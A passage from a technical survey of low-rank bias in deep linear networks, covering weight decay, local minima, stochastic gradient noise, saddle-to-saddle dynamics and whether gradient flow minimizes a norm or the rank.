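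Two different matrices can be optimal only if some singular value of Y equals τ*, so that 0 and s* are equally good. Kamber and Parhi prove that such targets form a set of measure zero. For any other target, the end-to-end matrix at the global minimum is unique, and every layer has the same Frobenius norm at every optimal choice of weights. The weights are not unique, because rotations between layers change neither the product nor the penalty.

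If λ raises the threshold above the largest singular value of Y, the unique minimizer is the zero matrix. For a target whose largest singular value is 1, this happens above λ = 1 at L = 2, above 0.40 at L = 3 and above 0.27 at L = 4. Kamber and Parhi tested the prediction by running 5,000 steps of gradient descent on random Gaussian targets with networks of depth 3 and 4, and the fitted matrix collapsed to zero once λ exceeded the predicted value. They had to search extensively over training settings at each value of λ, because the objective has local minima that are not global.

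### Local minima of every rank

Zero is always one of these local minima when L ≥ 3. If all the weights have size about ε, their product has size about ε^L, so the fit can improve by at most a multiple of ε^L, while the penalty is proportional to λε². For L ≥ 3 and small enough ε, the penalty exceeds the improvement in fit, however small λ is and however large the target. At L = 2 both terms are of order ε², and zero stops being a local minimum once the largest singular value of Y exceeds λ.

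Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022) prove this in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* for networks with one output, allowing random noise such as dropout in the hidden layers. Wang and Jacot (2024) state it in *Implicit Bias of SGD in L2-Regularized Linear DNNs* for networks with several outputs, applied to matrix completion.

The size of the region around zero from which training cannot escape depends on depth. For τ = 1 and λ = 0.1, the local maximum that separates zero from the useful minimum lies at s = 0.001 when L = 3 and at s = 0.010 when L = 4. If the layers are balanced, each has a singular value equal to the L-th root of s, which is 0.10 for L = 3 and 0.32 for L = 4. When the layers are also aligned to the target, singular values that start below these thresholds shrink to zero under gradient flow. Ziyin and colleagues warn that common initialization schemes can start a deep network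 inside this region when the inputs and targets are only weakly correlated. They also report that as they increased weight decay, the performance of ResNet18, a nonlinear image classifier, fell to that of a trivial model, whereas a linear regressor's never did. This drop resembles the collapse in linear networks, but the theorem does not cover ResNet18.

Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, classify all the critical points of the objective, the points where its gradient is zero. At each of them, the end-to-end matrix pairs its singular values with those of Y, and every fitted value is either 0 or one of the positive solutions of the equation for τ above. For L ≥ 3 the classification is as follows:

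- If the nonzero fitted values correspond to the largest singular values of Y, and each is the larger solution of its equation, the point is a local minimum. It is a global minimum if each fitted value, including each 0, is also the best choice for its own one-dimensional problem.
- If any fitted value is the smaller solution, or if the fit keeps a smaller singular value of Y while dropping a larger one, the point is a strict saddle, where the loss curves downward in some direction.
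- If the two solutions coincide for some singular value of Y, there are also non-strict saddles, which have no direction of downward curvature and can trap gradient methods. This requires an exact relation between λ and that singular value.

For the target with singular values 2, 0.45 and 0.33 and λ = 0.1, positive solutions exist for singular values above τ = 0.31 at L = 3 and above τ = 0.41 at L = 4. The three-layer network therefore has local minima of ranks 0, 1, 2 and 3, and its global minima have rank 2. The four-layer network has local minima of ranks 0, 1 and 2, and its global minima have rank 1. Gradient descent from random weights almost never converges to a strict saddle, so outside the exceptional values of λ it should end at a local minimum, but the theorem does not identify which one. The table above gives the rank of the global minimum, but a training run may produce a solution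 of higher or lower rank.

The spurious minima come from combining weight decay with three or more layers. Two-layer networks have none, because each of their critical points is either a global minimum or a strict saddle. Deeper linear networks trained on the square loss without weight decay also have none, because all their local minima are global. Chen and colleagues assume whitened inputs in their proofs, but Wang and Jacot also find several minima of different ranks in matrix completion.

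In a companion paper, *Error Bound Analysis for the Regularized Loss of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025) prove that close to the set of critical points, the distance to that set is at most a constant times the size of the gradient. Gradient descent that approaches the set then converges linearly, meaning that its error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The bound requires wide enough hidden layers and, given those, holds exactly when λ avoids the exceptional values, which at L = 2 are the singular values of Y. For example, the bound fails at L = 2 when Y is λ times the identity. If both layers are x times the identity, the distance to the only critical point, zero, is proportional to x, but the gradient is proportional to x³, so progress becomes very slow near zero.

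### A guarantee for gradient descent on inverse problems

None of these results shows that gradient descent from an ordinary random start reaches a good low-rank solution. Laus, Parkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks*, prove that it does for one class of problems. The signals are d-dimensional vectors in an unknown k-dimensional subspace, and a known matrix reduces each signal to m < d measurements. The network learns from examples to recover the signal from its measurements. Since the training measurements span only k of the m dimensions, the data do not determine how the network acts on the other m − k. The solution with the smallest weight norm maps those directions to zero and so has rank k.

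The theorem assumes that the measurement matrix roughly preserves the lengths of signals in the subspace. The initial weights are Gaussian with a standard scaling, and the required hidden width grows with d, the depth, and the stable rank and condition number of the signals. The weight decay is proportional to a chosen accuracy γ. With high probability, training then has two phases:

1. The training error falls by a constant factor at each step until it is of order γ. This takes few steps, and weight decay has little effect on the weights in that time.
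2. For a number of steps proportional to 1/γ and to the logarithm of the width, the training error stays of order γ while weight decay shrinks the part of the end-to-end matrix that acts outside the measured subspace. By the end, that part is smaller than a negative power of the width.

With weight decay, the final matrix is close to one of rank k, though its exact rank may be higher. This helps when test measurements contain noise, because the resulting error is proportional to √k. Without weight decay, the error grows like √d when m is well above k, since the untrained directions pass noise through to the output.

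The guarantee covers a fixed number of steps and does not establish convergence to a global minimum. It also does not show whether depth favors lower rank, because a single matrix trained with weight decay would also map the unmeasured directions to zero, since fitting the data does not require them. In experiments with 32 measurements of 64-dimensional signals from a 4-dimensional subspace, Laus and colleagues found that deeper networks suppressed these directions faster at similar training error. Their theorem does not explain this effect. Increasing λ also sped up the suppression but raised the training error.

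### Gradient noise and one-way changes in rank

In matrix completion, gradient descent may stop at a local minimum whose rank is higher than necessary. Wang and Jacot show that, in networks with at least three layers, the randomness of stochastic gradient descent can move the solution to a lower rank, but not back. In their version of the algorithm, each step draws one observed entry at random, computes the gradient of the squared error on that entry alone, and applies weight decay to all the weights.

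The asymmetry has the same cause as the minimum at zero. Suppose every layer has a small singular value w in matching directions. The gradient from any single entry changes w by at most a constant multiple of w^(L−1), while weight decay shrinks w in proportion to λw. For L ≥ 3 and small enough w, the decay is stronger whichever entry is sampled, so no sequence of sampled entries can make w grow again.

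By contrast, an unusual run of draws is enough to lower the rank. If every sampled entry comes from the same r rows of the matrix for long enough, the data provide no gradient for the weights that produce the other rows. Weight decay then shrinks those weights almost to zero, leaving the matrix with approximate rank r or less.

Wang and Jacot define a set B_r of weights that are bounded and nearly balanced, with every layer nearly of rank r or less. With suitable tolerances, B_r contains every critical point of rank up to r and none of higher rank. They prove that if the learning rate η is small enough, a training step that starts in B_r also ends in B_r. For r ≥ 1, training from any starting point is in B_r after T steps with probability at least (r/d)^T, where d is the smaller dimension of the matrix and T is of order 1/(λη), up to logarithmic factors. Because this bound is positive and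 holds from any starting point, training eventually enters B_r with probability 1.

That includes B_1, so a long enough run ends near a matrix of rank at most 1, even if fitting the data requires a higher rank. Stopping at the right time therefore matters, and Laus and colleagues note that the theorem does not exclude a low-rank solution that fits poorly. Wang and Jacot suggest starting with λ small enough for the network to fit the data, then using noise to lower the rank step by step. They support the first stage with a separate result for gradient descent without sampling noise. If training without weight decay would fit the data perfectly from the same starting weights, then with small enough λ and η the rank does not fall below the minimum needed to fit the data.

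The waiting times in the theorem can be very long. For a 2 by 2 matrix with λ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, 1/(λη) is 50, and a run of 50 draws from one row has a guaranteed probability of only about 10^(−15). The theorem also requires learning rates far smaller than 0.2, especially in deep networks. It assumes that draws are independent, but practitioners usually shuffle the data and use every example once before repeating any, which rules out long runs from a few rows.

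Jumps were nonetheless common in the experiments, which used larger learning rates. The task was the completion problem with a small visible entry ε, but with the rows swapped, so rank 1 again requires the missing entry to be 1/ε. With L = 3 and ε = 0.25, a network trained with λ = 0.1 and η = 0.2 dropped to rank 1 after about 2,000 steps. Wang and Jacot then started new runs from different points along this path, using λ = 0.001 and η = 0.02. Only the runs that started after the drop recovered the missing entry. With ε = 0.1, all five four-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps but none of the five three-layer networks did, although the theorem's bounds suggest that jumps become rarer with depth.

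The rank-1 completions in these experiments had a higher representation cost than the best rank-2 completions. At L = 3 and ε = 0.25, the costs are 7.87 for rank 1 and about 5.9 for rank 2. At L = 4 and ε = 0.1, they are 12.7 and about 8.0. Under the weak weight decay of the final phase, the global minimum therefore has rank 2, and the noisy phase had moved the networks away from it. This fits Wang and Jacot's argument that the chance of reaching a minimum depends on its rank rather than its loss.

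How much of the effect is due to noise is less clear, because the noisy phase also used 100 times as much weight decay as the quiet one. Networks that skipped the noisy phase did not reach the rank-1 solution even at ε = 1, where the cost falls steadily as the missing entry goes from 0 to its rank-1 value of 1, with no rank-2 minimum in between. But at λ = 0.001 and η = 0.02, weight decay alone shrinks the weights by only about 15 percent over the 4,000 steps of the quiet phase, which may have been too little.

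Gradient noise has a much weaker effect without weight decay. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, model training in this case as a continuous random process, assuming balanced and aligned layers. They find that the network still learns the target's singular values from largest to smallest, but more slowly. If the labels contain no noise, the randomness along each direction vanishes once the network has learned that direction. With weight decay, the fit is never exact, so single-entry gradients keep disturbing the weights even at a minimum, and the jumps that Wang and Jacot describe remain possible.

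## How gradient flow from small weights builds up rank

Without weight decay, no term in the objective shrinks the weights, so any bias toward low rank must come from the training path. Under the square loss, when training starts from small weights, one singular value of the end-to-end matrix typically grows to full size while the others stay close to zero, then a second one grows, and so on until the fit is exact. These steps are more sharply separated in deeper networks.

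### Why the layers stay balanced

Let G again be the gradient of the loss with respect to A. By the chain rule, gradient flow moves layer k according to

dW_k/dt = −(W_L ⋯ W_(k+1))^T G (W_(k−1) ⋯ W_1)^T.

Multiply this equation on the right by W_k^T, and the equation for layer k + 1 on the left by W_(k+1)^T. The right-hand side is the same in both cases:

−(W_L ⋯ W_(k+1))^T G (W_k ⋯ W_1)^T.

Under gradient flow, (dW_k/dt) W_k^T equals W_(k+1)^T (dW_(k+1)/dt). Adding each side to its own transpose gives the time derivatives of W_k W_k^T and W_(k+1)^T W_(k+1). These derivatives are equal, so the difference W_(k+1)^T W_(k+1) − W_k W_k^T is constant. Taking traces shows that the differences between the layers' squared Frobenius norms are constant too.

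Weights that start balanced therefore stay balanced, and small random weights stay nearly balanced. In the completion experiments of Arora and colleagues, the layers are 100 by 100 and the initial weights have standard deviation 0.001. The largest singular value of each layer starts at about 0.02, so the conserved difference has size at most about 0.0004. The difference stays that size as the layers' singular values grow, so it hardly matters once they have passed 1.

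### The growth rate of a singular value

The product rule combines the layer equations into one for A:

dA/dt = −Σ_k (W_L ⋯ W_(k+1)) (W_L ⋯ W_(k+1))^T G (W_(k−1) ⋯ W_1)^T (W_(k−1) ⋯ W_1).

For balanced layers, repeated substitution turns the factors on either side of G into powers of A A^T and A^T A, which removes the separate layers from the equation:

dA/dt = −Σ_k (A A^T)^((L−k)/L) G (A^T A)^((k−1)/L).

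Now write A as a sum of modes σ_r u_r v_r^T, each made up of a singular value and its two singular vectors. Because u_r and v_r keep unit length, dσ_r/dt = u_r^T (dA/dt) v_r. In the k-th term of the sum, the power of A A^T contributes a factor σ_r^(2(L−k)/L) and the power of A^T A contributes σ_r^(2(k−1)/L). The exponents add up to 2 − 2/L for every k, so the L terms are equal and

dσ_r/dt = L σ_r^(2−2/L) g_r, where g_r = −u_r^T G v_r.

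The number g_r, which this report calls the pull on the mode, is the rate at which the loss would fall if σ_r alone increased. Arora and colleagues prove the equation for any analytic loss that depends only on A, so the equation also holds for matrix completion and for the cross-entropy loss used in classification.

In a balanced network, each layer has singular value σ^(1/L) in this mode. A change in one layer's singular value changes A by that amount times the other L − 1 values, a factor of σ^((L−1)/L). Backpropagation multiplies the gradient for that layer by the same factor. The product of the two factors is σ^(2−2/L), and the L layers contribute equally.

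Dividing the equation by σ_r gives the relative growth rate, L σ_r^(1−2/L) g_r. With a single matrix, this rate falls as the singular value grows, so small singular values catch up. With two layers, the rate does not depend on size, so if one mode has a stronger pull than another, the ratio between them grows exponentially. With three or more layers, the rate increases with size, so a larger mode extends its lead even if the pulls are equal.

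### Two modes under constant pulls

Suppose two modes start at σ = 0.001, with fixed singular vectors and constant pulls g = 1 and g = 1/2. At L = 2, each grows exponentially. At L ≥ 3, the growth equation implies that σ^(−(1−2/L)) falls at the constant rate (L − 2)g, so we can compute both values of σ at any time.

| Depth L | Time for the first mode to reach 1 | Second mode at that time |
|---|---|---|
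| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 15.3 | 0.004 |

Most of the gain comes from the second and third layers. In the limit of infinite depth, the second mode would still be at 0.002, twice its starting value.

Two- and three-layer networks differ more sharply in how they respond to a smaller starting scale. If both modes start at 0.000001, the second mode is 0.001 for L = 2, about 32 times smaller than before. For L = 3 it is 0.0000078, about 770 times smaller. A two-layer network would have to start at about 6 × 10^(−11) to bring its second mode down to the same value. In general, if both modes start at a small value α, the second is of order α^(1/2) at L = 2 and of order α at L ≥ 3. However, the deeper network takes longer, needing 99 units of time at L = 3 compared with 6.9 at L = 2.

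The pulls are nearly constant near the start of training because, while A is close to zero, G barely differs from its value at zero and the loss is approximately linear in A. The first mode to grow therefore lies along the top singular vectors of −G. Later the pulls change, because fitting one mode reduces the error that drives it.

### Plateaus and effective rank

The simplest case with changing pulls is a fully observed target whose singular vectors A already shares. If the loss is half the squared distance to the target and τ_r is the target's r-th singular value, the pull is τ_r − σ_r, which falls to zero as the mode is fitted. At L = 2 the growth equation has an explicit S-shaped solution, and σ_r passes half its final value at time

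ln(τ_r/α − 1) / (2τ_r),

where α is the common starting value. This time increases without limit as α shrinks, but the rise itself takes a time of order 1/τ_r whatever α is. Smaller starts therefore lengthen the waits between rises without slowing the rises, and the loss curve develops plateaus.

Chou, Gieshoff and colleagues (2020) track the effective rank along such a path in *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization*. One of their targets is a symmetric 200 by 200 matrix with nonzero eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1. They train two layers, each starting at 0.01 times the identity, with step size 0.01. The formula above predicts that the three rises in effective rank occur at roughly 58, 108 and 460 steps.

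Chou and colleagues define effective rank as the nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value. It starts at 200, because all the singular values are equal, and drops to about 1 when the first mode grows. It then climbs to plateaus at 1.5 and 1.6, the values for the best rank-2 approximation and the target. The corresponding entropy-based effective ranks are 1, 1.89 and 2.29. Chou and colleagues prove that this drop and increase occur, and give explicit time intervals for the plateaus, for gradient flow at L = 2 and gradient descent at any L ≥ 2.

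These theorems assume that every layer starts at the same small multiple of the identity and that the target is symmetric and fully observed. Only one matrix fits such data, so the low-rank bias affects the intermediate stages of training but not the final solution. Chou and colleagues suggest using the intervals to decide when to stop training if the goal is a low-rank approximation.

With the identity start, the trained matrix also recovers only the positive eigenvalues of the target and sets the negative ones to zero. When the layers are balanced, a singular value that starts above zero cannot reach zero in finite time, so no eigenvalue of A can change sign. Making the first layer slightly smaller than the others breaks the balance, and Chou and colleagues prove that gradient descent then recovers negative eigenvalues as well, after first bringing them close to zero.

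For the same reason, the exact rank does not rise in steps. Bah and colleagues prove that under balanced gradient flow on the square loss, with inputs that span the input space, the rank of A is constant at all finite times and can fall, but not rise, in the limit of infinite time. If A starts with full rank, it therefore keeps full rank at all finite times, while the number of non-negligible singular values rises. Without balance, the exact rank can change. For example, if two 1 by 1 layers start at W_1 = 0 and W_2 = 1 and the target is 1, their product starts at 0 and immediately becomes positive.

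### Greedy low-rank learning

When some entries are hidden, the target does not fix the modes in advance. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, describe the path in that case by comparing it with an explicit algorithm, greedy low-rank learning. They work with symmetric matrices A = U U^T that have no negative eigenvalues, to which the general two-layer problem can be reduced. The algorithm starts from the zero matrix and repeats three steps:

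1. Compute −G at the current matrix and find its largest eigenvalue. If this is not positive, stop, because no such matrix fits better.
2. Append to U a new column, a very small multiple of the corresponding eigenvector.
3. Run gradient descent on all the columns of U until it reaches a stationary point.

Each round of greedy low-rank learning raises the allowed rank by one, but only after the best available descent at the current rank has ended. The older rank-one matrix pursuit also adds one direction at a time, but it keeps the earlier directions fixed and adjusts only their coefficients. On a 20 by 20 matrix of rank 3 with about a quarter of the entries visible, Li and colleagues found that greedy low-rank learning recovered the matrix fully, while rank-one matrix pursuit and nuclear-norm minimization did not.

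The algorithm needs one round to complete the 2 by 2 matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, t), where t is hidden. At the zero matrix, −G has rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), and its eigenvalues are about 1.62 and −0.62. The algorithm appends a small multiple of the eigenvector for the larger eigenvalue, then fits a single column (x, y). The visible entries require x² = 1 and xy = 1, so the algorithm fills in t = y² = 1. It stops at rank 1 because the fit is exact.

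For two layers, Li and colleagues prove that gradient flow follows the first round of this algorithm as the starting weights tend to zero. The starting matrix can be any small matrix with a component along the top eigenvector of −G, provided that the top eigenvalue is positive and strictly larger than the second. Near zero, the flow acts like power iteration, which finds a top eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying by the same matrix. By the time A has grown to a noticeable size, almost all of it lies along the top eigenvector. If the first round ends at a matrix that fits the data, gradient flow converges to the same matrix, so in the example it also fills in t = 1.

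Each later round also matches the algorithm, assuming gradient flow approaches the end point of the previous round with some component left along the next direction of growth. Li and colleagues expect this assumption to hold except in special cases, but they do not prove it. For L ≥ 3, they prove the match only for the first round, starting from a small multiple of the identity.

The paper also explains why depth helps in practice. Suppose a rank-1 matrix fits the data, and let μ_1 and μ_2 be the two largest eigenvalues of −G at zero. If A starts at α times the identity, the part of the solution outside rank 1 is of order α^(1 − μ_2/μ_1) at L = 2 and of order α at L ≥ 3. The constant-pull example is the case μ_2/μ_1 = 1/2. In the paper's main test problem, a 20 by 20 matrix of rank 3 with about 30 percent of the entries visible, the two eigenvalues are 6.23 and 5.41. The two-layer exponent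 is then about 0.13, so shrinking the part outside rank 1 tenfold in the first round would require an α about 40 million times smaller.

In experiments, gradient descent did pass close to the same sequence of matrices as the greedy algorithm, and it came much closer with three or four layers than with two. The deeper networks found low-rank solutions from starting scales as large as 0.001. Li and colleagues found little further benefit beyond three layers. In a separate simulation, after they rescaled time by depth, the paths differed clearly between depths 1, 2 and 4 but hardly at all beyond depth 16.

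### From saddle to saddle

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) studies the same process in weight space, for any differentiable convex loss on A that the zero matrix does not minimize. The point where all weights are zero is then a saddle, where the gradient vanishes but the loss can still decrease. Weights that start close to it stay nearby for a long time before leaving.

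The theorem takes the initial weights to be a single draw of independent Gaussians, which are not balanced, multiplied by a factor α that tends to zero at fixed width. If the largest singular value of G at zero is unique, gradient flow leaves the saddle along a path on which every layer has rank 1. The random draw affects this path only through rotations between the layers. The network behaves as if each hidden layer had a single unit, and it approaches a second critical point where A has rank 1.

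For L = 2 and L = 3 this happens with probability 1. For L > 3, Jacot and colleagues prove that the probability is at least 1/2 and conjecture that it is 1. With two layers, the loss curves downward in some direction at the origin, so the flow is guaranteed to escape. With more layers, the first L − 1 derivatives of the loss vanish there, and the proof for L > 3 does not rule out the flow stopping at the origin or at a saddle connected to it.

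The escape time is of order ln(1/α) for two layers and α^(−(L−2)) for L > 2 layers. Making the initial weights ten times smaller adds a constant to the escape time at L = 2, but multiplies it by 10 at L = 3 and by 100 at L = 4.

Jacot and colleagues conjecture that, after the first escape, the flow visits a sequence of saddles where A has rank 1, 2, 3 and so on, until it reaches a global minimum. In one of their runs, a four-layer network of width 100 completed a 10 by 10 matrix of rank 3. The training loss had three plateaus, one at each of the saddles of rank 0, 1 and 2.

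A proof faces two difficulties. With probability 1 for L ≤ 3, and at least 1/2 for deeper networks, a Gaussian initialization avoids the exceptional directions that would spoil the first escape, but the flow is not guaranteed to approach the next saddle from a suitable direction. Small random perturbations near each saddle would solve this. The second difficulty arises only for L > 2, where the later saddles have a more complicated shape than the one at the origin because the loss curves upward in the directions the network has already fitted, while its first L − 1 derivatives vanish in the directions that allow an escape.

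Known convergence theorems do not guarantee that gradient flow fits the data when L > 2. Assuming that the inputs span the input space, Bah and colleagues prove that gradient flow from almost every start reaches a global minimum if L = 2. If L > 2, they prove only that it reaches the best fit among matrices of some rank k, and k may be too small to fit the data.

*Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) groups these results under the name incremental matrix rank learning and notes that they can yield a proof of exact rank minimization under further technical conditions. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) extends the study of the first escape to nonlinear networks.

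### Matrix-completion experiments

Arora and colleagues used matrix completion experiments to test the mechanism where theorems about the whole training path are missing. Networks of depths 3 and 4 had lower error than those of depth 2 when few entries were visible. Each 100 by 100 target, of rank 5 or 10, was the product of two thin Gaussian matrices. They varied the number of visible entries in steps of 250 and used full-batch gradient descent, with step size 0.001 and initial weights of standard deviation 0.001. Training stopped when the loss fell below 0.000001 or after a million steps. The error was the Frobenius distance to the target divided by the target's Frobenius norm.

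The errors at depths 3 and 4 were indistinguishable, and with enough visible entries the error approached zero at every depth. Three runs from different random starts gave almost identical results. Replacing the visible entries with random linear measurements of the whole matrix produced the same pattern.

In the range where results differed by depth, the trained matrices had lower effective rank but higher nuclear norm than the fitting matrix with the smallest nuclear norm. This is evidence against an earlier conjecture that gradient flow minimizes the nuclear norm. Both differences were larger for deeper networks.

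A second set of runs tracked the ten largest singular values during training on a rank-5 target with 2,000 of its 10,000 entries visible. Each singular value stayed near zero for a while and then rose quickly at depth 2, and this pattern was sharper at depth 3. The final matrices had a few large singular values and many small ones, with a wider gap at depth 3. The same pattern appeared in training on 10,000 ratings from MovieLens, whose film ratings form a 943 by 1,682 matrix with most entries missing. Real ratings do not come from an exactly low-rank matrix, so the pattern does not depend on an artificial target.

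The growth equation describes the singular values but allows the singular vectors to rotate, whereas the constant-pull example keeps the vectors fixed. Arora and colleagues prove that the vectors can stay fixed only if they match those of G, and in these runs they stayed close to this alignment while A was changing. The example is therefore a reasonable guide to each stage of growth.

### Initialization scale and width

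In these experiments, halving or quartering the standard deviation of the initial weights strengthened the low-rank bias at depth 2 but had no visible effect at depth 3 or 4. This is expected from the scaling in α, because the unwanted modes are already negligible at L ≥ 3. Arora and colleagues suspect that two-layer networks might match three-layer ones, but only with initial weights far smaller than those used in practice.

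Whether weights count as small depends on the width. A random w by w matrix whose entries have standard deviation s has a largest singular value of about 2s√w, so a wide layer can be large even if each of its weights is tiny. Jacot and colleagues set the variance to w^(−γ) and find a change of behavior at γ = 1, as w tends to infinity:

- For γ > 1 the layers shrink toward zero as the width grows. The starting point is close to a saddle and far from any global minimum.
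- For γ < 1 the starting point is close to a global minimum and far from every saddle. The weights hardly need to move, a situation known as lazy training.
- At γ = 1 both distances stay roughly constant, and constant factors in the variance can change the outcome.

In the lazy case, the end-to-end matrix of a very wide network changes as it would under gradient flow on A alone, apart from a constant factor in speed. Depth then adds no bias, so in matrix completion the unobserved entries stay near their random starting values, as they do with a single matrix.

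Jacot and colleagues tested this on a 30 by 30 matrix of rank 1 with 20 percent of the entries visible. For γ < 1, the trained matrices had almost full rank, and their test error was about the same as or worse than that of the zero matrix. For γ well above 1, the error approached zero. The transition became sharper as the width increased. The proof of low-rank behavior applies only to fixed width and vanishing weights, so whether it extends to every γ > 1 remains a conjecture. Arora and colleagues used width 100 and variance 10^(−6) in their experiments, which corresponds to γ = 3.

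Faster convergence comes with a weaker low-rank bias here. In runs with four layers, the plateaus grew longer with width for γ > 1, kept roughly the same length at γ = 1, and disappeared for γ < 1. In a late-2025 survey of the field, Wendin and Altafini describe the same trade-off, in which networks initialized far from the origin converge faster but learn all the singular values at once. They also stress that width alone does not determine whether a network is lazy, since a suitable choice of initial weights can make a finite-width network lazy or prevent an infinitely wide one from being lazy.

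### Step size and stopping time

Gradient descent takes finite steps, which conserve the balance between layers only approximately. With the identity start and a fully observed symmetric target, Chou and colleagues show that this does not change the outcome as long as the step size is below

1 / ((3L − 2) M^(2L−2)),

where M is the larger of the initial scale of each layer and the L-th root of the target's largest singular value. If that singular value is 10 and the start is small, the limit is 0.025 at L = 2, 0.0066 at L = 3 and 0.0032 at L = 4. Up to a constant factor, convergence requires a limit of this kind. In the completion experiments of Arora and colleagues, step sizes below 0.001 made no noticeable difference.

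In practice, small steps make the plateaus very long. For networks with more than two layers, Li and colleagues increased the step size whenever the gradient was small, because gradient flow spends most of its time near saddles. Wendin and Altafini warn that the flat regions around saddles without downward curvature can cause a training run to stop too early. The resulting matrix still has a high training error, and its approximate rank is lower than the data require.

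## Does gradient flow minimize a norm, the rank, or neither?

The growth equation describes how gradient flow moves, but it does not identify which fitting matrix the flow reaches. A simple way to identify that matrix would be to find a quantity it always minimizes. When a single matrix A is trained from zero on the square loss, that quantity is the Frobenius norm. Each observation has the form ⟨M_i, A⟩ = y_i, where M_i is a known measurement matrix and ⟨M_i, A⟩ is the sum of the entrywise products of M_i and A. Every gradient is a linear combination of the M_i, so A remains one too, and the only fitting matrix of that form is the one with the smallest Frobenius norm. For products of matrices, researchers proposed first the nuclear norm and then the rank, but for each there is a 2 by 2 problem in which gradient flow does not minimize it.

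### The nuclear-norm conjecture

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, study two-layer products X = U U^T, with U square so that the rank is unrestricted. They start the flow at αX_0 for a full-rank X_0, run it to its limit, and then let α tend to zero. They conjecture that if the limiting matrix exists and fits the data, it has the smallest nuclear norm of all positive semidefinite matrices that fit. Gradient flow would then select the same kind of matrix as very weak weight decay does at L = 2.

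They proved the conjecture for measurement matrices that commute, with X_0 equal to the identity. Up to a constant factor in time, the flow is

dX/dt = R X + X R, where R = Σ r_i M_i and r_i = y_i − ⟨M_i, X⟩.

If the M_i commute, the solution is X = e^S X(0) e^S, where S = Σ s_i M_i and s_i is the integral of r_i over time. The M_i then share their eigenvectors, so each eigenvalue of X is αe^(2λ), where λ is the matching eigenvalue of S. Let N = S / (½ ln(1/α)). As α tends to zero, an eigenvalue of N tends to 1 if the matching eigenvalue of X has a positive limit, and otherwise is at most 1 in the limit. Any other fitting matrix Z without negative eigenvalues therefore satisfies trace(Z) ≥ ⟨N, Z⟩, up to an error that vanishes with α. Because N is a combination of the M_i, ⟨N, Z⟩ is the same for every matrix that fits the data, so it equals ⟨N, X⟩, which tends to trace(X). The trace of a matrix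 without negative eigenvalues is its nuclear norm, so no such matrix that fits the data has a smaller nuclear norm than the limit of X.

For example, suppose X is diagonal with entries x_1 and x_2, and the only observation is x_1 + 2x_2 = 2. The flow gives x_1 = αe^s and x_2 = αe^(2s), where s grows over time. When x_2 is close to 1, x_1 is about √α, so the solution tends to (0, 1) as α → 0, with trace 1. Gradient flow on x_1 and x_2 directly would end at (0.4, 0.8), with trace 1.2.

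The theorem does not cover most matrix completion problems, because the measurement matrices for a diagonal entry and an off-diagonal entry in the same row do not commute. The formula for X then fails, and alternating small steps can move X in directions that no combination of the M_i produces. Gunasekar and colleagues expected the errors r_i to change smoothly enough that these extra movements would become negligible as α tends to zero.

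In their experiments, gradient descent from small weights reached almost exactly the smallest possible nuclear norm when given 300 random measurements of a 50 by 50 matrix of rank 2. It still tended toward a low nuclear norm with 25 measurements, too few to recover the matrix. They also searched 3 by 3 completion problems systematically, trying 10,000 combinations of values for each of 15 patterns of four visible entries. When the starting weights were small enough, the nuclear norm differed from the minimum by no more than numerical error could explain.

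On the MovieLens film ratings, however, gradient descent on the factorized matrix reached a nuclear norm of 8,876, above the minimum of 8,391. Gradient descent on a single matrix reached 20,912. The factorized solution also had a lower test error than the minimum-norm matrix, 0.263 compared with 0.288. Gunasekar and colleagues acknowledged such gaps in several experiments and left open whether they came from the finite starting scale, numerical error or a flaw in the conjecture.

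### Doubts from deeper networks

When many entries of a low-rank matrix are visible, that matrix usually has the smallest nuclear norm of all the matrices that fit them, so recovering it is consistent with minimizing either the norm or the rank. Arora and colleagues ran completion experiments with few visible entries, where the two criteria select different matrices, and the solutions tended toward low rank rather than a small norm.

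Arora and colleagues also extended the commuting theorem to every depth and found that the flow still minimizes the nuclear norm. It does not always minimize the Schatten-2/L quasi-norm, which weight decay penalizes and which had been the natural guess for deeper networks. The earlier 2 by 2 problem with both diagonal entries visible and equal to 1 is a counterexample. If a three-layer network starts at a small multiple of the identity, A remains a multiple of the identity and ends at the identity, which has the smallest nuclear norm of any fit but not the lowest representation cost.

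The extension weakened the case for the conjecture. Depth does not affect the limit when measurements commute, but it clearly affected the results of the completion experiments, so the commuting case leaves out something important. Arora and colleagues conjectured instead that no single norm or quasi-norm describes the bias at any depth L ≥ 2.

### A problem in which every norm diverges

Razin and Cohen proved a stronger result using the completion problem introduced earlier, with rows (a, 1) and (1, 0), where a is hidden. Every fit has rank 2, but its effective rank falls toward 1 as |a| grows. The nuclear norm, √(a² + 4), and all other Schatten quasi-norms are smallest at a = 0, and minimizing any other norm keeps a within a bounded interval. The effective rank therefore cannot get close to 1 while a norm stays small.

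Let the end-to-end matrix during training have rows (a, b) and (c, d), and suppose the layers start balanced. The absolute value of its determinant is the product of its singular values. The growth equation implies that a shrinking singular value decays at most exponentially when L ≥ 2, so it cannot reach zero in finite time and the determinant never changes sign. With a single matrix (L = 1), the determinant can cross zero.

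If the determinant starts positive, then ad > bc throughout training. As the loss falls to zero, b and c tend to 1 and d tends to 0, so a must grow without limit to keep ad above bc. If ℓ is half the sum of squared errors, then d is at most √(2ℓ) in size and b and c are at least 1 − √(2ℓ). For ℓ below 1/2 this gives

|a| > (1 − √(2ℓ))² / √(2ℓ).

At a loss of 0.005, |a| is at least 8.1, and at 0.00005 it is at least 98. The other entries stay bounded, so every norm and quasi-norm of A also grows without limit. But Razin and Cohen show that the effective rank exceeds 1 by at most about 10√ℓ.

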